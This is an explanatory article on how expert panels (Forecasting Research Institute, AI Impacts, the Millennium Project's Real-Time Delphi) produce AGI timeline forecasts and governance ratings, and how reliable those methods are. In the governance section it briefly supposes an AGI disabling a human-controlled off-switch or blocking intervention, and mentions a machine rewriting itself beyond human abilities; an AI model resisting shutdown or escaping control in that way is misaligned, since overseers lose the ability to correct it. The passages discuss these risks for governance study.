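# Expert panels on artificial general intelligence: how the Millennium Project, the Future of Life Institute and others gather judgements on timelines, risks and governance, and how reliable these are

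## What is expert elicitation, and why is it used for AGI?

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgements from selected experts on a question that data cannot yet settle. Several organisations now use it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. They ask experts when AGI will arrive, how dangerous it might be and which rules should govern it.

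In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that more than half of the panel's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance and the year 2050.

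No dataset contains that answer. The same survey also included a question whose forecasts can be checked against published measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a system's success rate drops below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. There is no comparable series of measurements for AGI. It has never happened, so there is no past frequency to count, and there is no settled rule for turning success on software tasks into a claim about every desk job in the economy.

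Forecasting models also depend on judgement. Some forecasters project when computing power will reach an anchor point, such as an estimate of the brain's capacity. The trend in computing power comes from data, but someone has to decide that the brain is the right anchor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, reviews this method.

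Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts and its surveys of AI researchers, gives two reasons in the project's *FAQ* for asking people to guess. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, and a survey can refute that even if the respondents forecast badly. Second, policy already rests on guesses about the future. Where no trustworthy quantitative model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is making the decision. The first reason seems secure, since it only concerns what researchers believe. The second requires researchers to guess better than other people, and nobody has shown that they do on AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record on this particular event. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly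 reliable and wants readers to treat them as rough estimates.

### Four different products

News reports tend to describe everything a panel produces as what "experts say". That phrase covers at least four different kinds of output, only one of which can be checked directly against what later happens.

A **date or probability** is a claim about what will happen. If a panellist gives an event a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2030, anyone can then check whether it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute collects these forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. AI Impacts has collected them since 2016 by surveying researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals.

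A **rating of a proposal** is a claim about what would be good. The main producer of such ratings for AGI is the Millennium Project, a think tank that began work in 1996 after a three-year feasibility study with the United Nations University and other partners. It has 72 Nodes, which are self-organising groups of local institutions and futurists, and has had more than 4,500 contributors. It studied AGI governance in three phases. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that in the second phase, 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and guidelines and five models of global governance. (A Millennium Project overview page gives 229 experts in 47 countries for what appears to be the same study.) A high rating shows that the raters liked a proposal. It doesn't measure how likely governments are to adopt it, and if they did, nobody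 could observe what would have happened without it.

A **grade for an organisation** is a judgement of its present conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks outside reviewers to grade AI companies on their safety practices. The institute also campaigns on AI policy and published a widely signed open letter on AI safety in 2023, so it has a position of its own. Checking years later whether companies with poor grades had more accidents would test whether the grades are useful, but it wouldn't show whether a particular grade was right, because a reckless company can be lucky and avoid accidents.

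A **scenario** is a written account of one possible future. In the third phase of the Millennium Project's study, five authors wrote five accounts of AGI governance up to 2035, ranging from failure to success. They included Jerome Glenn, who also wrote a book on the subject, and Ben Goertzel, who wrote an early book on AGI. The scenarios are the work of individuals, though they drew on a panel's answers. Because the five futures conflict, most of them will not happen, but nobody will be judged wrong for that. Sarma and colleagues compare scenarios to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners look for situations that are plausible and would matter a great deal, without waiting for agreement on the odds.

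The two organisations are also linked by funding. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) acknowledges that the Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation helped to pay for the first phase of the governance study. This is not evidence that the money shaped the answers, but it is a reason not to count agreement between the Millennium Project and the Future of Life Institute as two wholly independent findings.

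### What it takes to score a forecast

If five panellists put the chance of some event next year at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the median is 30%. The mean is 42%, because the 90% answer pulls it up.

Now suppose that the event happens. Was 30% wrong? One case cannot tell, since things with a 30% chance do happen. So let the panel give 30% on ten separate questions, and let three of the ten events occur. The panel is then well calibrated: its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Its Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the three events that occurred the squared gap is 0.7² = 0.49, and for the other seven it is 0.3² = 0.09, so the score is

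(3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21.

A lower score is better. Suppose a rival panel gives 60% to five of the same ten questions, including all three whose events occur, and 0% to the other five. It is also calibrated, since three out of five is 60%, but its score is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.12. Its forecasts are more useful because they separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. A panel that answered 50% to every question would score 0.25.

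AGI will arrive at most once, perhaps decades from now, and nobody can work out a panel's calibration from a single event. Researchers can score the same people on nearer-term questions and hope the skill carries over, but Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee good calibration on an unprecedented one. Another approach is to look for questions that can be answered sooner and that bear on the distant one. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk. The experts in that study supplied the questions as well as the judgements, which is a less familiar use of elicitation and arguably a better one when the main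 event may be decades away.

A forecast also needs resolution, meaning a later finding of whether the event happened. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked whether most panellists *will agree* that AGI exists, since a vote is easy to count. But this kind of wording can make answers ambiguous, as an earlier LEAP question about scenarios for AI progress by 2030 showed. The Institute asked panellists to predict what the panel would say, and at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The blogger titotal, in the post *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, objected that these are different quantities. Someone who answers 20% for the fastest scenario may think it has a one-in-five chance of coming true, or may be sure that it won't and expect a fifth of the panel to misread events. The Institute corrected its wording but held that the main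 findings stood. titotal proposed asking directly about progress and adding separate questions that can be scored, which would at least keep beliefs about AI apart from beliefs about the panel.

The 2050 date needs similar care. Panellists gave that year on the assumption that the panel's agreement comes before 2100, and they put the chance of that at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%. So the answers imply something like a 40% chance by 2050, and the even-odds date falls later. (Only "something like", because the medians of two separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

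### Whom the panels consult

The phrase "leading experts" can refer to very different groups. For the first phase of its AGI study, the Millennium Project sought the views of 55 leaders from the United States, China, the European Union, Russia, the United Kingdom and Canada on 22 questions. Its draft report on the second phase describes the questions as having gone to all 55, but in a progress report to its planning committee in Dubai, the Millennium Project (2023) counted about 25 interviews and another 30 people whose views the team had "documented". A public statement is a good source for what a busy executive thinks, but it is weaker evidence on a question the executive was never asked. With a hand-picked list, there is also no way to tell how far its members differ from the leaders who were left out.

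The second phase drew on an open network. The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) is the public invitation to an online questionnaire in which participants could read one another's views and revise their own. It called for AGI experts as well as politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists. The mix makes sense because treaties are legal and political, and machine-learning engineers have no special knowledge of them. The organisers sensibly told people to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with, so the total number of participants can exceed the number who rated any one proposal.

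AI Impacts instead starts from a defined population. In 2023 its team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15%. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to answer, and the team paid respondents so that people with little interest in the topic would reply too. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, reports that the response rate fell to 10% in the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. The team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, who see new systems first but publish less and less at those venues.

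AI researchers are not necessarily experts on the social impacts of AI or on forecasting. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose the top answer, that this had been a particular interest. Forecasting is a different skill from neural network research, so the Forecasting Research Institute surveys superforecasters and a large sample of the public alongside its AI experts. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

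### One word, several events

Even a perfectly chosen panel's answers depend on how the question defines AGI, because the term does not refer to a single event. *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the Millennium Project's first-phase report, defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously, and that tackles novel and complex problems with strategies as good as a human's or better.

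The Millennium Project and the Forecasting Research Institute define AGI differently enough that a machine could meet one definition and fail the other. A machine that rewrote its own code and solved new problems brilliantly, but cost twenty times as much to run as the people it would replace, would be AGI under the Millennium Project's definition. It would be too expensive to count under the Institute's. A cheap machine that beat nearly all professionals at every kind of office work but could not alter its own code would be AGI under the Institute's definition, but not under a strict reading of the Millennium Project's. Someone could therefore forecast 2035 on one panel and 2050 on the other without being inconsistent.

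The wording of a definition can also vary within a single organisation. The definition in the invitation to the Millennium Project's 2023 questionnaire left out code editing and required only novel problem-solving strategies at or beyond human level, while the Millennium Project's *AGI Governance Phase 2 draft* (2024) includes code editing again. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article on its 2026 survey sets the bar at *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, while the main text sets it at the 90th percentile. These inconsistencies may matter little when experts rate a proposed treaty, but they could matter a lot when experts estimate a date.

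Other definitions in Sarma and colleagues' review include the automation of AI research itself and a score across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

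Forecasts can vary widely with how a question is worded. AI Impacts asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It separately asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, but in the latest round the date for a 50% chance was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio.hu.

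## How does a Real-Time Delphi work, and does it improve judgement?

The Real-Time Delphi, which the Millennium Project uses to question its panels about AGI, is an online version of the Delphi method. Researchers at RAND, which had strong ties to the US Air Force, began to develop the ideas behind Delphi in 1948 but, according to Dayé (2018), published them outside RAND only in the 1960s. They wanted to pool experts' knowledge without the usual problems of a meeting, where dominant people get their way and nobody likes to back down in public.

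*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) lists four features that make a procedure a Delphi. The panellists are anonymous, and they answer the same questions more than once. Between rounds, the organisers tell them how the group answered. The result is a statistical summary of the last round's answers, usually the mean or median, so the panellists don't have to agree on a joint statement.

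In a classical Delphi, the first round has no fixed questions. Panellists say which issues matter, and the organisers turn the replies into a questionnaire. In the second round the panel answers with numbers, and the organisers work out the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the third round panellists see these figures and may revise their answers. The organisers may ask anyone outside the middle half for a reason, which they pass on anonymously. They stop when the answers have more or less settled, even if people still disagree. Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to add rounds to try to force a consensus if the panellists have good grounds for their different answers. In practice, most organisers skip the open first round and write the questions themselves.

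### The same procedure without rounds

Every round of a conventional Delphi has to wait for the slowest panellist, so a full study can take months. In *RT Delphi* (2006), Gordon and Pease proposed dropping the rounds. Theodore Gordon tried this early on in a Millennium Project study of energy scenarios. In *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study* (2007), he judged the information to be about as rich as a conventional Delphi would have produced, though he was assessing his own invention.

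A Real-Time Delphi study starts with an invitation. For one on AGI and social coherence, which runs until 31 December 2026, applicants send Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project a paragraph about their work (Di Berardo, 2026, *Deadline extended*). Panellists then log in to HalnyX, a platform developed by 4CF, the Millennium Project's Poland Node. They rate proposals, estimate probabilities or rank options, and can add written reasons.

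The settings determine what panellists see next. *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (Steiner, 2026) describes the options in Durvey, a similar tool that Steiner helped to develop. Right after answering, panellists can see the group's average, how widely the answers spread, where their own answer falls and what other people wrote. In other versions, they see the group's answers only when they return to the questionnaire.

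Suppose a panellist called Ana logs in during the first week and is asked to rate, from 0 to 10, a proposal that every AGI developer should pass an outside safety audit. Nine people have rated it before her: 4, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10. Ana gives it a 3, because she doubts that auditors know how to test for the dangers that matter. The screen now shows a median of 8, with the middle half of the ten ratings between 6 and 9. Because Ana's rating is well below that range, the software asks her for a reason, and she types it in. She then reads a comment from someone who gave a 9, arguing that auditors can already check whether a company protects its models from theft, and that the harder tests can come later. Ana hadn't thought of that, and she raises her rating to 6.

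The median is still 8 and the share of people who gave a 9 or 10 is still 40%, but the mean rises from 7.3 to 7.6.

When Ana comes back two weeks later, ten more people have given ratings of 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 9, and several mention her worry about the auditors. The median has fallen to 7 and the share of 9s and 10s to 25%. She keeps her rating of 6. The nine people who answered before her could also come back and reconsider. If they don't, their ratings still count at the deadline, even though they gave them before there was much discussion to read.

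Asking outliers for their reasons is harder in a Real-Time Delphi than in a study with rounds, because the middle half of the answers keeps changing. Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, had planned to question any panellist whose answer differed from that of their own group by six points or more on a nine-point scale. They dropped the plan because the consensus changed over time, so an outlier could later stop being one.

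After the deadline, the staff write up the responses. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) covers a Real-Time Delphi that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Some 338 people signed in and 229 gave at least one answer, which probably explains why the Millennium Project's own accounts of the study's size differ so much. The staff "distilled" the written comments, so the report gives at least some of the arguments in shortened form. They did not condense the panellists' own ideas for governance models, which they thought were too rich to shorten.

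### Do Delphi panels give more accurate answers?

Nobody can say whether Ana's 6 is more accurate than her 3. To test whether Delphi improves judgement, researchers need questions with checkable answers, so they have asked people for almanac facts, such as the diameter of Jupiter, or forecasts of college football scores.

On balance, the studies favour Delphi. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright compiled studies comparing Delphi with a plain average of answers from people who never see one another's views. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods of group discussion.

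Only five of the 12 studies that favoured Delphi reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, according to Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter, and two of those five may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi was ahead more often than not, or by a margin too small to be statistically significant. The remaining two found a benefit only under certain conditions. In one, panellists got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would. In the other, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields, and less accurate on other questions. The count of 12 also doesn't show the size of the differences, which Rowe and Wright say are not always large.

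It is also hard to know how far these results apply to a panel on AGI. Most of the experimenters used students, and most showed them only the group's average, with no reasons. Rowe and Wright consider this a test of a weak version of Delphi, and suspect that a properly run one would do better. But the ordinary groups in these experiments were also unrealistic, since the members of a real committee know one another's strengths and care about the result. One study that found Delphi better than face-to-face groups on almanac questions found it worse on forecasts, although the forecasts may have been harder.

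Sackman attacked the method more harshly in *Delphi Critique* (1975), judging it against professional standards for experiments and opinion questionnaires, including those of the American Psychological Association. He blamed the poor quality of the early studies on researchers who knew too little social science. Rowe and Wright accept that much of the early work was sloppy. They say later experimenters were better trained but had still produced little evidence on how best to run a Delphi. In 2001, a defender of the method could therefore cite a favourable count of studies but could not say with much confidence what caused the gains.

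### Why people change their answers

A panel's answers can move closer together without becoming more accurate. Suppose the right answer to a question is 60, and five panellists say 20, 30, 40, 60 and 60. Their mean is 42. If everyone then moves halfway towards the mean, the answers become 31, 36, 41, 51 and 51. The range has shrunk from 40 to 20, but the mean is still 42, which is 18 too low.

The mean improves only if the panellists who are wrong move more than those who are right. If the two who said 60 don't move and the other three move halfway, the mean rises to 45.6. If only the two move halfway instead, it falls to 38.4, which is further from the truth than before.

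Rowe and Wright describe a theory that Delphi works because the more expert panellists keep their answers while the less expert ones move towards the average. In their own 1996 experiment, the people who were more accurate at the start did change their answers less. A rival theory is that confident people keep their answers, whether or not they know more. One study from the 1970s found that confident panellists moved less, but Rowe and Wright found no sign of this in their experiment. Which theory is right matters for AGI because nobody has a record of predicting such an event. If the confident people on a panel are not the well-informed ones, revising answers could make the group's answer worse.

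The kind of feedback panellists see also affects how they revise their forecasts. In the same experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants the group's averages, gave others the group's reasons, and asked a third set to answer again without either. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other participants made bigger changes, which didn't tend to make their forecasts more accurate. Other researchers had already found that showing people only an average was no better, or even worse, than asking them twice. A panellist who sees only the average can learn that she is in a minority, but not whether the majority has thought of something she hasn't. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend collecting reasons from everyone, not only from the outliers, since two people can give the same number for quite different reasons.

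A more recent experiment also suggests that changing one's mind does not necessarily improve one's answer. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) varied the size of the group whose opinions people saw before they could revise a forecast. People in the smallest and largest groups were more likely to change their minds than people in mid-sized ones, but group size had no effect on how much their forecasts improved.

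Reading other people's reasons takes time, however, and Belton, Wright and colleagues tested in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* whether it overloads participants. They recruited 252 people online and asked each of them ten short-term forecasting questions, such as whether the United States and China would resume trade talks. Each participant then saw between 6 and 18 answers with reasons, two-thirds of which contradicted their own answer. Even in the largest groups, of 19, people found the work only moderately demanding, although a wide variety of arguments made it feel harder. This suggests that a panel of 19 is manageable, which fits Rowe and Wright's advice to use between 5 and 20 experts. The Millennium Project's 2023 study had more than ten times as many participants. Few of them can have read everything the others wrote, and someone who only skims the comments learns little more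 than the average answer.

### What the real-time version gains and loses

The studies above tested Delphis with rounds. Far fewer people have tested the real-time version, and they have mostly looked at agreement and convenience. Gnatzy and colleagues compared the two formats in 2011 and found no significant difference in the results. But Quirke and colleagues point out that the two surveys took place at different times and with different participants and data. A real difference could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

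Quirke and colleagues ran a randomised trial comparing a three-round Delphi with a real-time one. They wanted to decide which outcomes every study of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function in newborn babies, should measure. They assigned 222 parents, health workers and researchers to one of the two versions, and everyone rated the importance of possible outcomes from 1 to 9. In the real-time version, participants saw the group's ratings as soon as they had given their own.

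The clearest advantage of the real-time format was its higher completion rate. In the real-time group, 83% completed the survey, compared with 54% who completed all three rounds in the round-based group. The real-time survey was also open for 14 weeks instead of 20. Completion matters because when many people drop out of a Delphi, those with dissenting views are more likely to leave, according to research cited by Belton and colleagues. A panel can then appear to have reached agreement when some of the dissenters have left.

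The real-time participants rarely changed their minds, though. Excluding the first 17 people, whom the researchers recruited early so that later participants would have responses to look at, 86% of the ratings never changed. Most people had in effect filled in an ordinary questionnaire and then looked at a chart. Quirke and colleagues conclude that the real-time version produced better convergence, which is true of the people who revised their ratings. In the real-time group as a whole, however, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, fell from 1.92 to 1.87, slightly less than the fall from 2.17 to 2.08 in the group that used rounds.

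The order in which people joined also mattered. Among those who changed a rating, the researchers estimate that the first person to join moved 78% of the way to the group's final average, while the last moved all the way. Part of this gap is probably due to timing, since late arrivals see an almost final average and early ones see a figure that will still shift. But it still means that early answers can influence later ones. Steiner acknowledges that each participant responds to slightly different information, and Durvey lets organisers hide the group's answers until enough people have responded. The 17 early participants in the trial served much the same purpose, but they didn't remove the effect.

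The two formats also gave somewhat different lists. Of the 92 outcomes, the real-time panel judged 65 important enough to include and the three-round panel 50. The panels classified about a quarter of the outcomes differently, although neither rejected anything the other had accepted. Some of this may be chance, as two randomly chosen groups would disagree a little even with identical questionnaires. The trial is good evidence that a Real-Time Delphi is quicker and keeps more of its panel, but it can't show whether the format improves people's judgements, because there is no correct list to compare the two with.

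### When agreement is not the aim

Many users of Delphi would reply that this is irrelevant to their work because they aren't trying to forecast anything. In a *policy Delphi*, which is used for questions about what ought to be done, the organisers look for the strongest arguments on each side rather than a consensus.

The Millennium Project's 2023 study fits that description fairly well. One proposal was that if an AGI breaks its operating rules, people should be able to turn it off and it should also turn off automatically. A commenter warned that human error could trigger such a switch, or that an attacker could use it, and suggested shutting down separate modules instead. That comment is useful to anyone drafting a regulation, no matter how few panellists thought of it. Others questioned whether the United Nations could enforce any of the rules, or preferred competition to regulation.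 The Millennium Project also sees some educational value in letting people sign in just to read the proposals, which suggests that the study is meant to do more than count votes.

This is a good defence of the comments, but not of the numbers. The same report ranks the proposals by the percentage of raters who gave them a 9 or 10, and that ranking depends on who answered, in what order, and whether they came back. Two of the proposals for a UN agency finished at 57% and 56%, a gap of only two or three people even if all 229 rated both. Ana's move from 3 to 6 would not have changed that gap, but a handful of raters moving from 8 to 9 could have reversed the order.

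## What did the Millennium Project ask about AGI, and what did its panels answer?

The Millennium Project's AGI study had three phases. Phase 1 gathered the views of 55 "AGI leaders", Phase 2 was the 2023 Real-Time Delphi, which drew on those views, and Phase 3 produced five scenarios of AGI governance up to 2035. The Millennium Project (2026) released all three in one 169-page report on 15 August 2026. In its press release, it presents the report as a means of changing the world's course on AGI, so the people who ran these panels were not neutral about the subject.

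### Twenty-two questions for 55 people

For Phase 1, a Millennium Project steering committee reviewed articles, conference proceedings and online sources, and wrote 22 questions. Three are about how AGI might emerge and what could go wrong if it is not governed well. Three are about values, including how to achieve alignment (getting a system to act on the goals people want it to have). Eight are about governance, seven are about control, and the last is about what else needs attention. Some questions assume a lot. For example, one is about which enforcement powers a UN convention on AGI will need, although no such convention existed. But another is about whether attempts to govern AGI could do harm, which gave sceptics a chance to object.

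The committee then picked 55 people. They include Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Also among them are a doctoral student, a science fiction author and six people who stayed anonymous, five of them at Chinese or Russian institutions.

Some of the 55 gave interviews and others sent written answers. For the rest, the staff collected statements online. In its August 2026 press release, the Millennium Project described the material as interviews with 55 thinkers. This contradicts both the Phase 1 report and what the organisers said in Dubai in 2023, when they counted about 25 interviews.

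Altman's entry shows why the difference matters. His answer to the question about the path from today's AI to AGI covers why OpenAI releases its systems gradually, but not which technical approach will get there. An interviewer could have asked him again, but his views were taken from YouTube and OpenAI's blog.

People could also skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question. The staff printed some answers from ChatGPT, which is not on the list of 55, among the human ones. ChatGPT's recommendations for preventing an AGI arms race include joint research and disclosure rules. In the next answer, an anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Sciences doubts that any treaty can stop countries from racing, arguing that competing for resources is part of human biology.

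### Disagreement about the path to AGI

The experts disagreed on the opening question of how today's AI might lead to AGI. Ben Goertzel thought that developers could build AGI from parts that essentially already existed, by connecting a large language model to a system that reasons with logical rules and another that "evolves" new ideas. He thought this might take only a few years, and that the resulting machine could then rewrite itself until it far exceeded human abilities. Goertzel heads SingularityNET, a decentralised AI network that runs a system of this kind, so he was also describing his own product.

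Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought there was much further to go. He said that language models seemed to lack a coherent picture of the world, and that nobody knew how to make a machine plan at several levels of detail at once. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, looks 50 or 60 moves ahead. A robot that planned the same way, with a command to its motors every millisecond, could plan only about 50 milliseconds ahead, which isn't enough to cross a room. People manage because they can think "go to the kitchen" without planning each muscle movement. Russell expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI, and said it could take considerably longer.

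Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted developers to abandon generative models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He favoured machines that learn how the world works by observing it and then use that knowledge to plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called reinforcement learning the likely path to AGI.

These disagreements affect which rules could work. One anonymous contributor, who had retired from the OECD, explained that if AGI requires far more computing power than current systems, governments only need to watch a few very large AI companies, cloud providers and chipmakers. If better algorithms or clever combinations of existing models are enough, many more people could build it and governments would have to police all of them. A limit on chips would therefore be promising in the first case but fairly useless in the second. Phase 2 included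 a proposal for controlling chips, but nobody asked the raters which case they had in mind.

The 55 also disagreed about whether governments can control AGI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that countries had managed to ban biological weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave 17 reasons why AGI is a more serious problem than nuclear weapons. Several bear directly on inspection and treaties, such as that bomb factories are relatively easy to spot and that making one bomb doesn't let anyone deploy 100,000 more straight away. Goertzel thought that what AGIs do and who owns them would matter more than regulation. The former OECD contributor wanted people to start planning for a pause of 10 to 20 years, in case researchers conclude that nobody can keep a superintelligence safe.

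The Millennium Project didn't ask for a date, though some people volunteered one. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said AGI might be a few years away, maybe within a decade. Hinton said 20 years or less and wouldn't rule out five. Bart Selman, a professor at Cornell, thought it possible by 2025. These answers shouldn't be combined into a median, because Selman was saying what was possible and Russell was guessing how long the work would take. The staff nonetheless wrote in the summary of the Phase 2 report that many AGI experts thought AGI could exist in three to five years. That may have been a fair impression of what experts were saying in early 2024, but it isn't a result of either phase.

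### Forty-one possible requirements

Millennium Project staff used the Phase 1 answers to draft 41 possible requirements for AGI governance, then put them to the wider panel in six questions. Four of the six assume a UN agency that certifies each country's procedures for licensing AGI. Anyone who opposed such an agency could object only in the comments or by giving low marks. All six questions cover only nonmilitary AGI, which caused some confusion. Two-thirds of the raters gave a 9 or 10 to an agency's ability to deter AGI arms races. One commenter saw a contradiction in trying to prevent an arms race by licensing civilian systems, and another asked how a civilian agency would control what armies build.

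The Phase 2 report gives the percentage of raters who scored each item 9 or 10, but not the average rating or the number of raters for any of the 41 items. The comments mention some 7s and 8s, but the report doesn't state whether the scale started at 0 or 1. It reports a total of 2,109 answers to 12 questions. If each person's reply to a question counted as one answer, an average of about 176 people answered each question.

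The largest share of respondents, 75%, gave a 9 or 10 to the requirement that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent people from intervening. The requirement that an AGI identify itself as AI and never as a person received 74%, and the requirement that unauthorised people or machines be unable to operate or change it received 73%. The lowest share, 28%, went to drawing on the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties when designing the UN agency. Two items received 29%: software inside every AGI that lets authorities audit it continuously, and a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability". The questionnaire also had a box marked "Others", which 31% rated 9 or 10, a higher share than any of these last three items received.

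The raters generally rated rules for machines more highly than ways of enforcing them. Only 47% gave top marks to unscheduled inspections by authorised third parties, and 40% to letting the UN agency look at an AGI's code. But a ban on disabling the off-switch wouldn't achieve much if nobody could check whether a developer had complied. One participant said they gave a set of rules higher marks because the rules were clear and applied strictly to the AGI itself. Inspection raises questions about who inspects and whether a company's secrets are safe, so people may agree with the aim and still hesitate over the means.

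Small differences between the percentages mean little, because similar items got quite different scores. While 74% of raters gave a 9 or 10 to making an AGI identify itself as AI, only 60% did so for making it specify that its output comes from an AGI. The off-switch item got 75%, but a similar item, which would stop an AGI from turning its own or another AGI's power switch on or off, got 66%. The paired items are not identical. For example, an AGI that can't switch itself off might be a problem in an emergency. But the 14-point gap between the two labelling rules suggests that the wording, or the raters' mood by the fifth question, affected the scores quite a lot.

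### Why a low share doesn't mean opposition

Suppose ten people rate two proposals. All ten give the first an 8, while three give the second a 10 and seven give it a 2. The first has a higher average, 8 compared with 4.4, but the second has a higher share of 9s and 10s, 30% compared with zero. The 28% for learning from weapons treaties could therefore come from a panel that otherwise gave mostly 7s and 8s, or from one that gave mostly 2s, and readers can't tell which from the published figures.

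The comments suggest that at least some participants who withheld top marks liked the proposals. One liked the idea of UN governance software in every AGI but gave it a 7 because it didn't seem realistic. Another called several items sound but gave two of them 8s, doubting that the UN could carry them out. Practical considerations can also raise a score. One participant gave a 10 to monitoring for early signs of superintelligence, mostly because a high score would make people more likely to discuss it.

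So one rater may have been scoring how good an idea was, another whether it would work, and a third whether it deserved attention. The proposal that users keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, got 33%, but a government drafting a rule would learn more from the objections than from that number. One commenter feared for users' privacy, and others doubted that anyone would keep or enforce such logs. Another supported the proposal because flight recorders made the causes of plane crashes easier to find.

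### Five models of global governance

Participants also rated how effective five kinds of global governance would be, this time on a five-step scale from "very high" to "very low". The staff published all the ratings for these questions.

| Model | Raters | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, businesses, academics and NGOs, helped by narrow AI systems | 179 | 90 | 54 | 35 |
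| UN AGI agency, with some tasks left to existing UN and trade bodies | 184 | 85 | 54 | 45 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 187 | 84 | 57 | 46 |
| Most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 180 | 75 | 41 | 64 |
| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 78 | 63 | 49 |

The Millennium Project reports the shares of "high" and "very high" ratings as 51, 47, 45, 42 and 41%, in that order. The top two figures are slightly too high because the staff rounded the "high" and "very high" percentages before adding them. The correct shares are 50.3% (90 of 179) for the multi-stakeholder body and 46.2% (85 of 184) for the UN agency. The gaps between neighbouring models are small enough for chance to explain them.

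The supervised chip centres and the agency with two divisions had similar support, at 42% and 41%, but about 36% of raters expected the chip centres to have low or very low effectiveness, compared with 26% for the agency. Some commenters thought it was too late to control chips, or that anyone with a gaming computer could soon develop AGI, while another worried about creating a single valuable target for hackers. The objections to the two divisions were milder. Several people couldn't see where narrow AI ends and AGI begins.

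Participants rated each model separately, so they could give high marks both to a UN agency and to AGI that nobody owns, even if the two would be hard to combine. The five models received 412 favourable ratings in total, from roughly 180 to 190 raters each, so a typical participant thought about two of them would work well. The staff wrote in their summary that most of the panel agreed on global and national governance with many stakeholders, and that "some" preferred a decentralised system with less regulation. Yet the decentralised model was only one or two points behind the UN agency. A high rating for it may not be an endorsement, since several commenters said that decentralised development would happen anyway.

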